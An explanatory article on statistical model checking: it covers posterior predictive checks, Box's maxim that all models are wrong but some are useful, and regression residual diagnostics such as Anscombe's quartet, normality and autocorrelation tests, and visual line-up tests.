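# Model checking and posterior predictive checks: how a statistical model can be falsified and still be useful

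## What a statistical model is and how it is fitted

Model checking assesses whether a statistical model fits the data. After fitting a model, an analyst works out what data it would tend to produce and judges whether the data actually collected differ from that in a way that matters. In one common method, the posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, which uses probability distributions to describe uncertainty about unknown quantities, but statisticians of every school check their models and share most of the ideas below.

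Suppose an analyst has the results of 20 trials, such as whether each of 20 patients recovered, and 7 were successes. Twenty trials can turn out in 2²⁰ ways, a little over a million. A probability distribution for the data assigns a probability to each of these outcomes, and the probabilities add up to 1. A statistical model is a set of such distributions. In practice it is a very small set, and the lecture notes *Statistical models* describe model-building as ruling distributions out. The usual model for success-or-failure trials keeps only the distributions in which every trial has the same chance of success and no result affects any other.

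That leaves one distribution for each possible chance of success between 0 and 1. This unknown chance, written θ, is the model's parameter. A person chose the model rather than deriving it from the data. According to the same notes, no arbiter can settle which model is true, so two statisticians may well disagree.

Once θ has a value, the model gives a probability to every possible set of results. Any particular sequence with 7 successes and 13 failures has probability θ⁷(1 − θ)¹³. After the trials the results are fixed, and the same expression, read as a function of θ, is the likelihood. There are 77,520 sequences with exactly 7 successes, so the chance of getting 7 is 77,520 times this expression, which is 18% if θ is 0.35, 7% if θ is 0.5 and 0.1% if θ is 0.7. These are probabilities of the data under different values of θ, not probabilities of θ, so they need not add up to 1. The likelihood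 is highest when θ is 7/20, or 0.35, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate.

To make probability statements about θ itself, a Bayesian needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the different values of θ were before the data came in. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood to give the posterior distribution, the probability distribution of θ once the analyst has taken the data into account:

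p(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) × p(y | θ)

Here y stands for the data, p(θ) for the prior and p(y | θ) for the likelihood, and ∝ means "proportional to"; a constant makes the total probability 1. With a uniform prior, the posterior is just the likelihood rescaled. It is a Beta distribution, where Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ to the power a − 1 times (1 − θ) to the power b − 1. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, in Bayes Rules!, gives the general rule for updating a Beta prior, which is to add the successes to the first number and the failures to the second. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so 7 successes and 13 failures give a posterior of Beta(8, 14). Its mean is 8/22, or 0.364, and its standard deviation is 0.10. It puts 95% of its probability between 0.18 and 0.57, a wide range because there were only twenty trials.

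In Bayesian work the prior is part of the model, and a strong prior can outweigh the data. In an example from the textbook chapter *Posterior predictive checking*, 21 of 35 students (60%) preferred to treat "data" as a singular noun. The analyst's prior, based on figures from the news site FiveThirtyEight, carries as much weight as 1,091 earlier answers, 864 of them for the singular. The posterior mean is 0.786, only slightly below the prior mean of 0.791. A uniform prior would have given a posterior mean of 0.595.

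### Predicting new data

Fitting a model means working out what the data imply about its parameters. The analyst can then predict the results of 20 further trials, assuming that the model covers the new trials as well as the old. If θ described only the original 20 patients, it could not be used to predict the result for the twenty-first. McCullagh (2002), in *What is a statistical model?*, argued that inference is impossible unless the model extends to the whole domain of interest, which for prediction includes all future units.

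The next 20 results are uncertain because they would vary by chance even if we knew θ exactly, and because we don't know θ exactly. The quick way to predict them is to treat a single estimate of θ, say 0.35, as the true value, but this accounts only for the chance variation and ignores our uncertainty about θ.

To keep both, the analyst draws a value of θ from the posterior, simulates 20 trials with that value, and repeats this many times with a fresh θ each time. The results build up the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of new data averaged over the posterior. For new data ỹ its formula is

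p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

and in this example it can be worked out exactly.

| Successes in the next 20 trials | Plug in 0.35 | Plug in the posterior mean, 0.364 | Average over Beta(8, 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Chance of 12 or more | 2.0% | 2.7% | 8.1% |

Averaging over the posterior makes 12 or more successes about three times as likely as plugging in the posterior mean does, although both predictions have the same mean. The averaged prediction has a variance of 8.45, of which about 4.4 comes from chance and 4.0 from uncertainty about θ.

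The same effect appears in the chance of two failures in a row. Averaged over the posterior, this chance equals the plug-in figure, which is the square of the mean chance of failure, plus the posterior variance of θ. The average is always larger because the two trials share one unknown θ, so a failure on one makes a failure on the other more likely. In an example in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) based on only five observations, the averaged probability is 0.375 and the plug-in probability is 0.340. For the Beta(8, 14) posterior, which is based on 20 trials, the figures are 0.415 and 0.405.

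The gap closes as data accumulate, but plugging in can give very bad predictions in small samples. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) describes the worst case. If the true chance of success is 0.6, there is a 6.4% chance that the first three trials all fail. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then 0, so the plug-in prediction is that every future trial will fail. With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of success on the next trial would be one in five.

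Non-Bayesians face the same difficulty. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) notes that plug-in intervals typically miss their stated coverage because they ignore the error in the estimate. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the sample size. In model checking, predictions that are too narrow make real data look surprising more often than they should.

### Test quantities, reference distributions and p-values

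Whole data sets are hard to compare, so analysts usually compare summaries. A test quantity, written T(y), is a number computed from the data alone, such as the average, the largest value or the count of successes. Its reference distribution describes which values it would take, and how often, if the model had produced the data. To get this distribution by simulation, the analyst generates replicated data, as if the whole experiment were run again with the same number of observations. The slides of *BDA lecture 8a*, from Aki Vehtari's course on Bayesian data analysis, distinguish replicated data from a prediction of the next observation.

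The p-value indicates where the observed value falls in the reference distribution. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value.

If the model fixes θ at 0.5 and T is the number of successes, the reference distribution is centred on 10. The probability of a result at least as far from 10 as the observed 7 (7 or fewer, or 13 or more) is 0.26, so seven successes would not be unusual. There is only one reference distribution here because θ has a known value. When θ is unknown, the analyst has to decide how to handle it, and much of the later argument over posterior predictive p-values stems from that decision.

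A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if the model, and everything else the calculation relies on, were correct. It does not show which part is wrong. One head in 10 flips gives a p-value of 0.02 for a fair coin, and the coin may be biased, the flips may have influenced one another, or the person recording them may have been careless. The 0.02 is also not the probability that the coin is fair, because the calculation assumes that it is.

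A small p-value also does not mean a large discrepancy. Suppose 50.5% of trials succeed and the model fixes θ at 0.5. With 200 trials, 101 of them successes, the p-value is 0.94. With a million trials and the same success rate, it is below 10⁻²¹. The discrepancy is the same in both cases, and only the amount of data differs.

A large p-value is also weak evidence for a model. The p-value of 0.26 for θ = 0.5 does not show that θ is 0.5, since a model that fixes θ at 0.3 gets 0.81 from the same kind of test. Wasserstein and Lazar point out that many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. They also warn against basing a conclusion only on whether p passes a threshold such as 0.05. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *The American Statistical Association statement on p-values* says that researchers in much of psychology usually declare a hypothesis false when p is below .05, and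 calls this "bad science".

### Estimating, choosing and checking

Estimation is one of three tasks that use the same ingredients and are often confused. It means inferring a model's parameters while taking the model as given. The estimate that θ probably lies between 0.18 and 0.57 assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of success. If they weren't independent, the calculation would still give a Beta(8, 14) posterior. More data would narrow the posterior, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the model is right.

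Model selection compares several models to find which one fits the data best relative to the others. The Bayesian version, described in the textbook chapter *model comparison*, gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose one model fixes θ at 0.5, the other puts a uniform prior on θ, and each has prior probability one half. The fixed model gives exactly 7 successes in 20 trials a probability of 0.074. The uniform model spreads its probability evenly over the 21 possible counts and gives 0.048. After the update, the fixed model has probability 0.61 and the uniform model 0.39. These probabilities add up to 1 only because the analyst considered no other models, and they would be the same if all 7 successes had come in a row. The fixed model's higher probability therefore doesn't guarantee that either model is good.

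Model checking tests whether the data look like something a model could plausibly have produced, without comparing it to a rival model. Gelman, Meng and Stern, writing in 1996, thought it indispensable for Bayesians in particular, because a Bayesian analysis conditions on the whole probability model and can be very misleading when that model is far from plausible. Every conclusion drawn from the posterior assumes that the model holds. The opening of *Fundamentals of Bayesian Data Analysis*, the second part of a standard textbook, calls this the "tautological aspect" of formal Bayesian inference and presents model checking as the way out of it. However, according to course notes from the Predictive Science Lab, an analyst may reject a model that does very badly in a predictive check but cannot accept one that does very well.

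*Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) treats the three jobs as stages that an analyst moves back and forth between, fitting a series of models and learning from the ones that fail. This is a fair description of good practice, but it leaves a difficult question about the checking stage.

Nobody who applies the binomial model to 20 patients believes that all 20 had exactly the same chance of recovery. Statisticians commonly say that all models are wrong, even before testing them. The section *Posterior predictive checks* in the textbook *Bayesian Analysis with Python* says the purpose of such a check is "not to dictate that a model is wrong; we already know that!" So the analyst learns nothing new from a rejection about whether the model is true. With enough data, a sensitive check will reject almost any model, as the check on the million trials did over a difference of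 half a percentage point. With few data, a model may pass only because there are too few to reject it. Analysts still check their models, and quite often keep using one that has failed. According to the lecture notes *Model Checking*, the real question is whether the model is good enough for the purposes of the analysis, and the problem is how to specify "good enough".

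## Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful

The best-known answer to how a false model can be useful comes from George Box (1919–2013), a British statistician who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison: "All models are wrong, but some are useful." The maxim doesn't explain how to tell which models are useful. Box's papers go further by describing how scientists work with models that they expect to replace.

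### How the wording developed

Box published the first half of the maxim in 1976, in a paper called "Science and Statistics". In SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, the statistician Rick Wicklin found "all models are wrong" twice in the paper, but not the complete maxim. Box drew practical advice from the phrase each time. Since no amount of elaboration will produce a correct model, he argued, a scientist should look for an economical one. Statisticians call this parsimony, which usually means having few parameters. Box also advised scientists to "be alert to what is importantly wrong" and not worry about mice when there are tigers about, which he called worrying selectively.

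The usual 95% interval for an average of 100 measurements assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed. If the errors are independent but spread evenly over a range, the interval still covers the true average about 95% of the time. If they are normal but each has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, coverage falls to about 85%. In Box's terms, non-normality is the mouse here, a minor error, and correlation is the tiger, a serious one. Box had written in 1953 about how little non-normality harms some tests.

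The full sentence first appeared as a heading in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979), a paper that Box gave at a US Army workshop in April 1978. In it he defended simple models on several grounds. A simple model can bring out what is simple in the truth, and fewer parameters usually make the estimates more precise. There is also no natural point at which to stop elaborating a model. An analyst who starts with normal errors may worry that extreme values are more common than a normal distribution implies, and add a parameter to allow for them. The errors may also be skewed, or correlated in time, and each possibility requires more parameters. Even then, the analyst may have chosen the wrong curve or left out an input.

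Box's example was the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but Box valued it because it often gives a good approximation and its form comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. He saw no need to ask whether such a model is true. If "truth" means the whole truth, the answer must be no. For Box, the only question of interest was whether the model is "illuminating and useful".

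*Empirical Model-Building and Response Surfaces*, which Box wrote with Norman Draper in 1987, is about using polynomials to approximate unknown relationships, such as how a chemical process's yield varies with temperature. The maxim appears on page 424, followed by a rarely quoted warning that "the approximate nature of the model must always be borne in mind", according to MacTutor's *George Box*. The quotations site WIST places another version on page 74, where the practical question about models is "how wrong do they have to be to not be useful". Wicklin could not find this version when he looked, but it is more helpful because it treats wrongness as a matter of degree.

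The idea is older than Box. Von Neumann (1947), in *The Mathematician Part 2*, remarked that truth is "much too complicated to allow anything but approximations", though only in passing in an essay on where mathematical ideas come from. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch came much closer to Box's maxim at a conference in Aarhus in May 1973. In *All Statistical Models are Wrong!*, he held that every model is "basically wrong" and will fail a test given enough data. He opposed relaxing the test when data were plentiful. The analyst had to accept that the model had failed and then ask whether the failure mattered.

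Rasch's example was the textbook pendulum, a heavy point swinging without friction on a weightless string in a vacuum. Nobody has ever seen such a pendulum, but its equation describes a real one well for a short time, until the real pendulum's swings become noticeably smaller. With a friction term added, the equation works for days before another systematic deviation appears. A physicist could correct for air resistance next, but Rasch saw no need, because the model was already good enough to measure the strength of gravity to seven decimal places.

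Rasch was less relaxed about a second case. In the 1890s Walter Weldon recorded 26,306 throws of twelve dice, and fives and sixes came up 33.77% of the time instead of the 33.33% expected from fair dice. With so many throws, that difference is enough to reject the hypothesis that the dice were fair. Per Martin-Löf, whose paper Rasch was discussing, had proposed a measure of the distance between data and model called redundancy, which was only 0.000024 for these dice. Rasch asked what one should think if repeated experiments kept showing deviations in the same places. A discrepancy that is tiny overall may be concentrated in the part of the model that somebody needs.

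### The gas law in numbers

The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume of one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules), T the absolute temperature and R a constant of nature. The constant b allows for the room the molecules take up, and a for the attraction between them. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·L²/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol. At 300 K, or 27 °C, the two equations give these pressures:

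| Volume of one mole (litres) | Ideal law (bar) | Van der Waals (bar) | Ideal law too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 | 1.014 | 1.010 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.99 | 4.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 24.9 | 22.4 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 49.9 | 40.0 | 25% |

At 24.6 litres, which is roughly atmospheric pressure, the molecules are far apart. Their size adds 0.002 bar to the ideal figure and their attraction takes off 0.006 bar. At half a litre, their size adds 4.7 bar and their attraction takes off 14.6 bar. The law is equally false in both places, but it is excellent in one and poor in the other. (The van der Waals equation is a simplification too, so the percentages are only approximate.)

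A significance test would not distinguish the two cases, because with enough readings it would reject the ideal gas law in both. Suppose a pressure gauge has a random error of 1% per reading. The average of 100 readings at 24.6 litres then has a standard error of 0.1%, so it would fall about four standard errors from the law's prediction, and the test would reject the law. At half a litre, a single reading would be enough to reject it. To decide where the law is safe to use, an engineer needs the size of its error, given in the last column of the table, and a tolerance for the job. An error of 0.4% hardly matters for filling a balloon, but an error of 25% could matter a great deal for a pressurised tank.

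### The loop between theory and practice

Box's 1976 paper describes learning as a loop. The scientist starts from a tentative model, deduces what the data should look like if the model holds, and compares this with the data collected. The discrepancy acts like the error signal in a control system. The scientist uses it to revise the model, much as a thermostat uses the gap between the set and actual temperatures to control the heating. The revised model leads to new predictions, and the loop starts again. Adding a friction term to Rasch's pendulum model was one pass through this loop.

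The discrepancy can guide the revision because it may reveal an input that the model omits. In the 1979 paper, Box treated a model's error term as the combined effect of all the inputs the investigator had left out, usually because nobody knew about them. If the errors show a pattern, such as a run of low yields that begins with a new batch of raw material, the investigator may be able to identify one of these inputs and add it to the model. Ideally, the remaining errors are noise with no pattern, unrelated to any other input.

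Because the model can be revised later, the analyst need not foresee everything that could go wrong. But Box thought a good analyst should allow for the most common departures from the start. For example, measurements taken one after another are very likely to be correlated. He regarded this preparation and the later checking as complementary. Even so, he wrote, the process offers only the pursuit of a perfect model, much as the Declaration of Independence promises only the pursuit of happiness.

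Repeating the loop can also change the purpose of a study. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) describes a factory experiment meant to find conditions that would raise a product's yield. The investigators found none, but they did find conditions that gave the same yield in half the time, which doubled the plant's throughput and made a costly extension unnecessary.

### Estimation and criticism

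In the same 1982 paper, Box divided inference into estimation and criticism, his name for model checking, and described the two as alternating throughout an investigation. He thought many disputes in statistics arose because statisticians wanted a single kind of inference when science needs two.

He showed the division by factoring the model. Let A stand for all its assumptions, including the prior. Then

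p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A)

The first factor is the posterior distribution, which is used for estimation and takes A as given. The second, p(y | A), is the probability that the whole model assigns to the data, and it provides information about whether A is adequate. The analyst can calculate this distribution before seeing any data and then check whether the actual data fall in an improbable part of it. Box had published a check based on this idea in 1980.

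In Box's example, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials, and 10 new trials follow. If 3 succeed, the posterior has a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If 8 succeed, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.09. The posterior after 8 successes looks as orderly as the one after 3, but under the model the probability of 8 or more successes was only 0.13%, so either something very unusual has happened or one of the assumptions is wrong.

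Box assigned estimation to Bayesian methods and criticism to frequentist ones, which judge a result by how often it would occur in repeated sampling. He thought statisticians should preferably be both Bayesian and frequentist. Bayes' rule can help criticize a model only when there are rival models to compare it with. Criticism needs formal tests because people can find some pattern in almost any set of data.

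### Objections

The British statistician David Cox commented in 1995 that it does not help to say that all models are wrong, because the word "model" already implies simplification. His logic is hard to dispute, and the maxim gives no information about any particular model. It is still useful as a reminder to analysts who take a large p-value as confirmation of a model, and to those who discard a good approximation because a huge sample produced a small p-value.

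In a 2009 talk at a statistics conference, Thad Tarpey objected to calling models wrong. Gelman's *All Models are Right, Most are Useless* reproduces the abstract. Tarpey calls a model a means of extracting information from data and an approximation to an infinitely complex truth. A poor approximation is useless, but a model can be correct without being the true model. Suppose that y is on average 2x + 3z, and that z is on average half of x. A model that omits z gives y a slope of 3.5 on x. That slope is correct for predicting y from x alone, and wrong only if someone interprets it as the effect of changing x while z stays fixed.

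Tarpey is right that the fault here lies in the reading. But statisticians still need a word for a model that does not contain the data-generating process, because the usual formulas for standard errors and p-values assume that the model contains it. "Wrong" is a suitable word as long as nobody takes it to mean "bad". The ecologist Jeremy Fox, commenting on Gelman's post, added that models are often useful because they are wrong, since leaving out minor factors makes the effects of the important ones easier to see.

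In *Statistics as a Science, Not an Art* (2015), Mark van der Laan, a biostatistician at Berkeley, raised the most serious objection to how people use the saying. He called it "complete nonsense" and complained that statisticians quote it to justify convenient models that they know to be unrealistic. In his view, nothing stops the analyst from choosing a set of distributions large enough to include the true one, even if that set must include every possible distribution. He compared using false assumptions in statistics to building a spaceship on them, which would kill the astronauts.

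*In Response to 'Statistics as a Science, Not an Art'* (Lavine, 2015) answered with data on carbon escaping from the soil of the Harvard Forest. The study region had fuzzy boundaries, nobody had sampled it at random, and the scientists also wanted to learn about soils elsewhere. Lavine could see no true model there and no true quantity to estimate. But the logarithm of the carbon flow rose almost linearly with soil temperature, which was worth knowing. Christopher Tong, in a letter printed with Lavine's, used the spaceship example to defend false models. Engineers use Newton's mechanics to keep spacecraft from tumbling, even though relativity and quantum theory have shown it to be false, because the newer theories would make the calculation intractable. Tong nevertheless agreed that statisticians too often choose a model because it is familiar or available in their software.

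Van der Laan replied that the physicists' models describe their data very accurately, unlike models in typical biostatistical work. He also pointed to a problem with false models. When the true relationship is a curve, the slope of a fitted straight line depends on how much weight the analyst gives each observation. For the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, with the observations spread evenly, equal weights give a slope of 1, while weights proportional to x give a slope of 1.2. The textbook claim that weighting changes only the precision of the estimate holds only if the true relationship is a straight line.

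His remedy also has a drawback. For the 20 patients in the earlier example, the set of all distributions certainly includes the true one, but the analyst would have to learn more than a million unknown probabilities from a single sequence of results. To learn anything, the analyst has to assume something that may be false. Van der Laan himself comes fairly close to Box's view when he allows a false "working model" if it is very accurate, provided that the analyst judges the uncertainty without assuming the model is true.

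The remaining objection is a demand for evidence. In a note added to Rasch's remarks, Svend Kreiner said that anyone who wants to keep using a model that has failed a test must show that it is adequate for the purpose, and may not simply say that every model fails with enough data. Lavine's approach to the soil data meets at least part of this demand. After finding the nearly straight line, he would point out where it bends, which other predictors improve it, and how its residuals depart from the ideal.

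## Checking a regression model through its residuals

Lavine would examine the residuals, which are the observed values minus the values his fitted line predicts. Statisticians have devised many plots and tests for finding patterns in the residuals of a linear regression, and each usually checks one assumption.

### The model and its assumptions

A linear regression model treats an outcome y, such as the yield of a field, as a weighted sum of predictors plus an error. With one predictor x, the equation for observation i is

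yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + εᵢ

Here β₀ is the intercept, β₁ is the slope, and the error εᵢ is the distance of yᵢ above or below the true line. Analysts usually estimate the line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points.

The textbook standard errors and p-values depend on four assumptions. The equation has the right functional form, so the errors average zero at every value of x. The errors are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. They have the same variance, σ², at every value of x, and they follow a normal distribution. These assumptions are about the errors, so y doesn't have to be normally distributed. If x takes two widely separated values, for example, a histogram of y can have two humps even though the errors are normal.

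### Why residuals differ from errors

Analysts don't know the true line, so they can't observe the errors and use the residuals instead. Least squares fits the line as closely as possible to the data, so the residuals are generally smaller than the errors. If the model has an intercept, the residuals also sum to zero and are uncorrelated with the fitted values, which are the model's predictions for the observed cases. They do correlate with y, even when nothing is wrong. If the model explains 64% of the variance of y, that correlation is 0.6. Analysts therefore plot residuals against the fitted values rather than y, because a plot against y would show an upward trend even for a sound model.

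The size of a residual also depends on the observation's leverage, h, which is how far its fitted value moves when its y rises by one unit. With one predictor,

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where n is the number of observations and x̄ is the mean of x. Points with extreme values of x have high leverage because they can tilt the line towards themselves. The variance of a residual is σ²(1 − hᵢ), so these points tend to have small residuals even when all the errors have the same variance. The standardized residual corrects for this:

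standardized residual = eᵢ / (s√(1 − hᵢ))

Here eᵢ is the residual and s = √(Σeᵢ² / (n − 2)) is the estimate of σ. If the model holds, roughly one standardized residual in 20 falls outside −2 to 2.

### Four data sets with the same fitted line

In 1973 Francis Anscombe, a statistician at Yale, published four small data sets to show why analysts should draw graphs. Scientific American reports that he complained that statisticians learn to believe "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". Each set has 11 points, and Futility Closet (2021) reproduces most of them. Least squares gives all four sets the same line, y = 3.00 + 0.50x, and the same residual standard deviation, 1.24. In each set, x explains 67% of the variance of y. According to GraphPad's software user guide, the slope's standard error and p-value also match.

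| Data set | What a plot shows | Largest standardized residual | Highest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Scatter around a straight line | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| II | A smooth curve | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| III | A straight line and one point far above it | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| IV | Ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19 | 1.57 | 1.00 |

The model suits only set I. In set II the residuals rise from −1.90 at the left end to 1.27 in the middle and fall back to −1.90 at the right. None of them is large, so looking for outliers would not turn up any.

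In set III, ten points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of 0.35, and the remaining point pulls the slope up to 0.50. That point's standardized residual of 3.00 understates how unusual it is, because the point also inflates s. With 11 points and two coefficients, no standardized residual can exceed 3. If the analyst estimates the line and s from the other ten points, its standardized residual rises to about 1,200.

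Residual checks fail completely on Set IV. Ten of its points share the same x, so the point at x = 19 alone determines the slope. The line passes through this point whatever its y, so its residual is zero and its standardized residual is 0/0. If somebody had recorded that y wrongly, the residuals would not show it. The analyst would have to look at the leverages or plot the data.

### Curvature and unequal spread

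The usual first check is a plot of the residuals against the fitted values. If the model holds, the points scatter around zero with no trend and an even spread. An arch like the one in set II suggests the wrong functional form, and a fan shape suggests that the error variance is not constant.

This plot may not show every fault. With several predictors, the fitted value combines them all, so a curve in one predictor may be hard to see unless the analyst also plots the residuals against that predictor. An omitted variable may also leave no pattern, as in Tarpey's example, where the regression that leaves out z can have perfect-looking residuals.

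The plot can also suggest a fault where there is none. Ten normal errors typically span about three standard deviations, and a hundred span about five. So if most observations have low fitted values, the residuals will seem to fan out on the left even when the variance is constant.

Ramsey's RESET test (1969) checks a regression's functional form. The analyst adds the square, cube and fourth power of the fitted values to the regression as extra predictors, then tests whether all their coefficients are zero. The test detects simple bends well but does poorly with curves that have many turning points, which these powers cannot fit.

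The Breusch–Pagan test (1979) checks for constant variance by regressing the squared residuals on the predictors. If the variance is constant, the predictors should explain almost none of the variation in the squared residuals. In the common version, the test statistic is the number of observations times the share of variation explained. With one predictor, the 5% critical value is 3.84, so if the predictor explains 5% of the variation across 100 observations, the statistic is 5.0 and the test rejects constant variance.

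The basic test fits a straight line to the squared residuals, so it can miss a spread that is wide at both ends and narrow in the middle. In Anscombe's set II, the squared residuals are large at both ends because of the curve, and the test statistic is zero. Adding x² as a predictor of the squared residuals would help, but the analyst has to think of adding it.

### Normality

To make a normal quantile plot, the analyst sorts the residuals and plots each against the value expected at that rank in a normal sample. In a sample of 11, for example, the smallest value should lie about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. Normal residuals fall close to a straight line whose slope estimates σ. Skewed residuals form an arc. With heavy tails, meaning too many extreme values, the lowest points drop below the line and the highest rise above it. The plot gives an idea of what is wrong, but small normal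 samples also stray from the line, so the analyst has to judge how much straying is too much.

The Shapiro–Wilk test (1965) replaces this judgement with a number. *Variations of Q-Q Plots* (Loy, Follett and Hofmann, 2015) explains that the test compares two estimates of σ, one from the slope of the quantile plot and one from the ordinary standard deviation. For normal data the two should agree, and the statistic W is close to 1. The test is very powerful compared with other normality tests, but a low W does not show whether the cause is skewness, heavy tails or a single outlier.

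The Jarque–Bera test uses two summaries of shape. Skewness, S, measures asymmetry and is 0 for a normal distribution. Kurtosis, K, measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a normal distribution. The statistic is

JB = (n/6) × (S² + (K − 3)²/4)

and its 5% critical value is 5.99. Suppose the residuals have a skewness of 0.3 and a kurtosis of 3.4. The second bracket is then 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.13. With 100 observations JB is 2.2 and the residuals pass. With 1,000 observations JB is 21.7 and the test rejects normality, although the shape is the same. The result changes at 277 observations.

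The critical value is an approximation for large samples. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library, recommends the test only for more than 2,000 observations, but 21.7 is so far above 5.99 that the approximation doesn't change the result here. The econometrician Giles (2014) writes that the test often fails to detect non-normal errors in small samples, and that a regression without an intercept needs a longer formula.

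The Jarque–Bera test also misses any non-normal distribution with the same skewness and kurtosis as the normal. Suppose a sixth of the residuals equal −1.73, two thirds equal 0 and a sixth equal 1.73. Their skewness is 0 and their kurtosis is 3, so the JB statistic is zero however large the sample. Estima, which makes econometric software, considers such a match highly unlikely in practice because residuals that aren't normal typically have heavy tails.

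A more common difficulty is that each residual mixes the errors of all the observations. It equals (1 − hᵢ) times its own error minus a weighted sum of the others, and sums of independent errors tend towards a normal distribution. In a small sample, or in a model with many predictors, the residuals can therefore look more normal than the errors are.

A normality test can also reject because the errors have unequal variances, even if each error is normal. Suppose half the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and half a standard deviation of 3. Their combined kurtosis is 4.92, which gives a JB of 15.4 with 100 observations. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, found the same problem in simulated examples. When they left a cubic term out of the model, RESET correctly rejected it, but so did the Breusch–Pagan test for unequal variance and the Shapiro–Wilk test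 for normality.

### Independence

To look for correlated errors, the tiger in Box's terms, the Durbin–Watson statistic compares each residual with the one before it:

d = Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ²

The Durbin–Watson statistic d is roughly 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between neighbouring residuals, so a value near 2 means no correlation. A correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, gives d of about 1.4. With 100 observations and one predictor, that is low enough to reject independence.

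The Durbin–Watson statistic d depends on the order of the data. For Anscombe's set II, d is 2.19 in the order he printed the points, and the residuals look independent. Sorting the points by x lowers d to 0.38, because neighbouring points on a curve have similar residuals, and the statistic then detects the curvature that the Breusch–Pagan test missed. Analysts whose data have no natural order can sort them in the same way, but a value of d near 2 in an arbitrary order is very weak evidence that the model fits.

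Durbin–Watson also ignores correlation between residuals that are further apart. In quarterly data, for instance, each residual may resemble the one from the same quarter a year earlier. Portmanteau tests combine several of these correlations into one statistic. Box and David Pierce published one in 1970, and the version in common use today is Ljung–Box (1978):

Q = n(n + 2) Σ rₖ²/(n − k)

Here rₖ is the correlation between residuals k steps apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to a limit that the analyst chooses. Suppose that with 100 quarterly observations the correlation four steps apart is 0.3 and all the others are zero. The Durbin–Watson statistic is about 2, which gives no sign of correlation. The Ljung–Box Q is 9.56. With a limit of four steps the critical value is 9.49, so the test just rejects, but with a limit of ten steps the critical value is 18.31 and it does not. Including more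 steps makes it harder to detect a correlation at one particular step, so it helps to know in advance where correlation is likely.

### Picking the real plot out of a line-up

Each of these tests requires the analyst to decide in advance what to look for. Plotting the residuals does not require this, but people easily see patterns in random scatter. In *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a method modelled on the police line-up that keeps the flexibility of plots and still gives a valid p-value.

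The analyst simulates 19 sets of residuals from the fitted model, plots them, and hides the real residual plot at a random position among them. Someone who has not seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the model is right, the real plot is another random draw, and the viewer has a one in 20 chance of choosing it. A correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05. If three of five independent viewers choose it, the p-value falls to about 0.001.

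The simulated residuals must come from a model whose coefficients and variance are unknown. For normal linear regression, the analyst can solve this exactly by drawing random normal numbers, regressing them on the real predictors, and rescaling the resulting residuals so that their sum of squares matches that of the real residuals. The unknown parameters then drop out. For more complicated models, Buja and colleagues suggest plugging in parameter estimates or simulating from the posterior predictive distribution.

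Astronomers had done something similar by hand in 1954. To test a model of how galaxies cluster, Elizabeth Scott and her colleagues generated a synthetic photographic plate of about 2,700 galaxies and compared it with a real one.

One of the line-ups in the 2009 paper shows residuals from a regression of Boston house prices, plotted in the order of the data file. The real residuals vary less from one observation to the next than the simulated ones, apart from two large swings between about observations 350 and 400. Buja and colleagues suspected that neighbouring districts were listed next to each other in the file and that the model lacked some geographical variable. A Durbin–Watson test might have detected the correlation, but would not have shown where the swings were.

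To compare people with tests, Li and colleagues recruited 443 people online, who made 7,974 judgements of 1,152 line-ups. In most line-ups, the real plot came from a regression that was wrong in a known way, either because it left out a curve, ranging from a simple U to a shape with many turns, or because its errors had unequal variance. Sample sizes were 50, 100 and 300. The main comparison used line-ups with an evenly spread predictor, each judged by 11 people.

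RESET rejected 69% of the models with a missing curve, while people rejected 32%. Among the models with unequal variance, Breusch–Pagan rejected 76% and people 56%. People rejected only one model that the relevant test had passed. It had 50 observations and a spread that was wide at both ends, and Breusch–Pagan narrowly failed to reject it (p = 0.056). Making the tests stricter did not make their decisions match people's, so tests and people must respond to somewhat different features of the data. RESET did poorly on the curve with the most turns, and Li and colleagues recommend including powers of the fitted values up to the sixth in the test, instead of the fourth.

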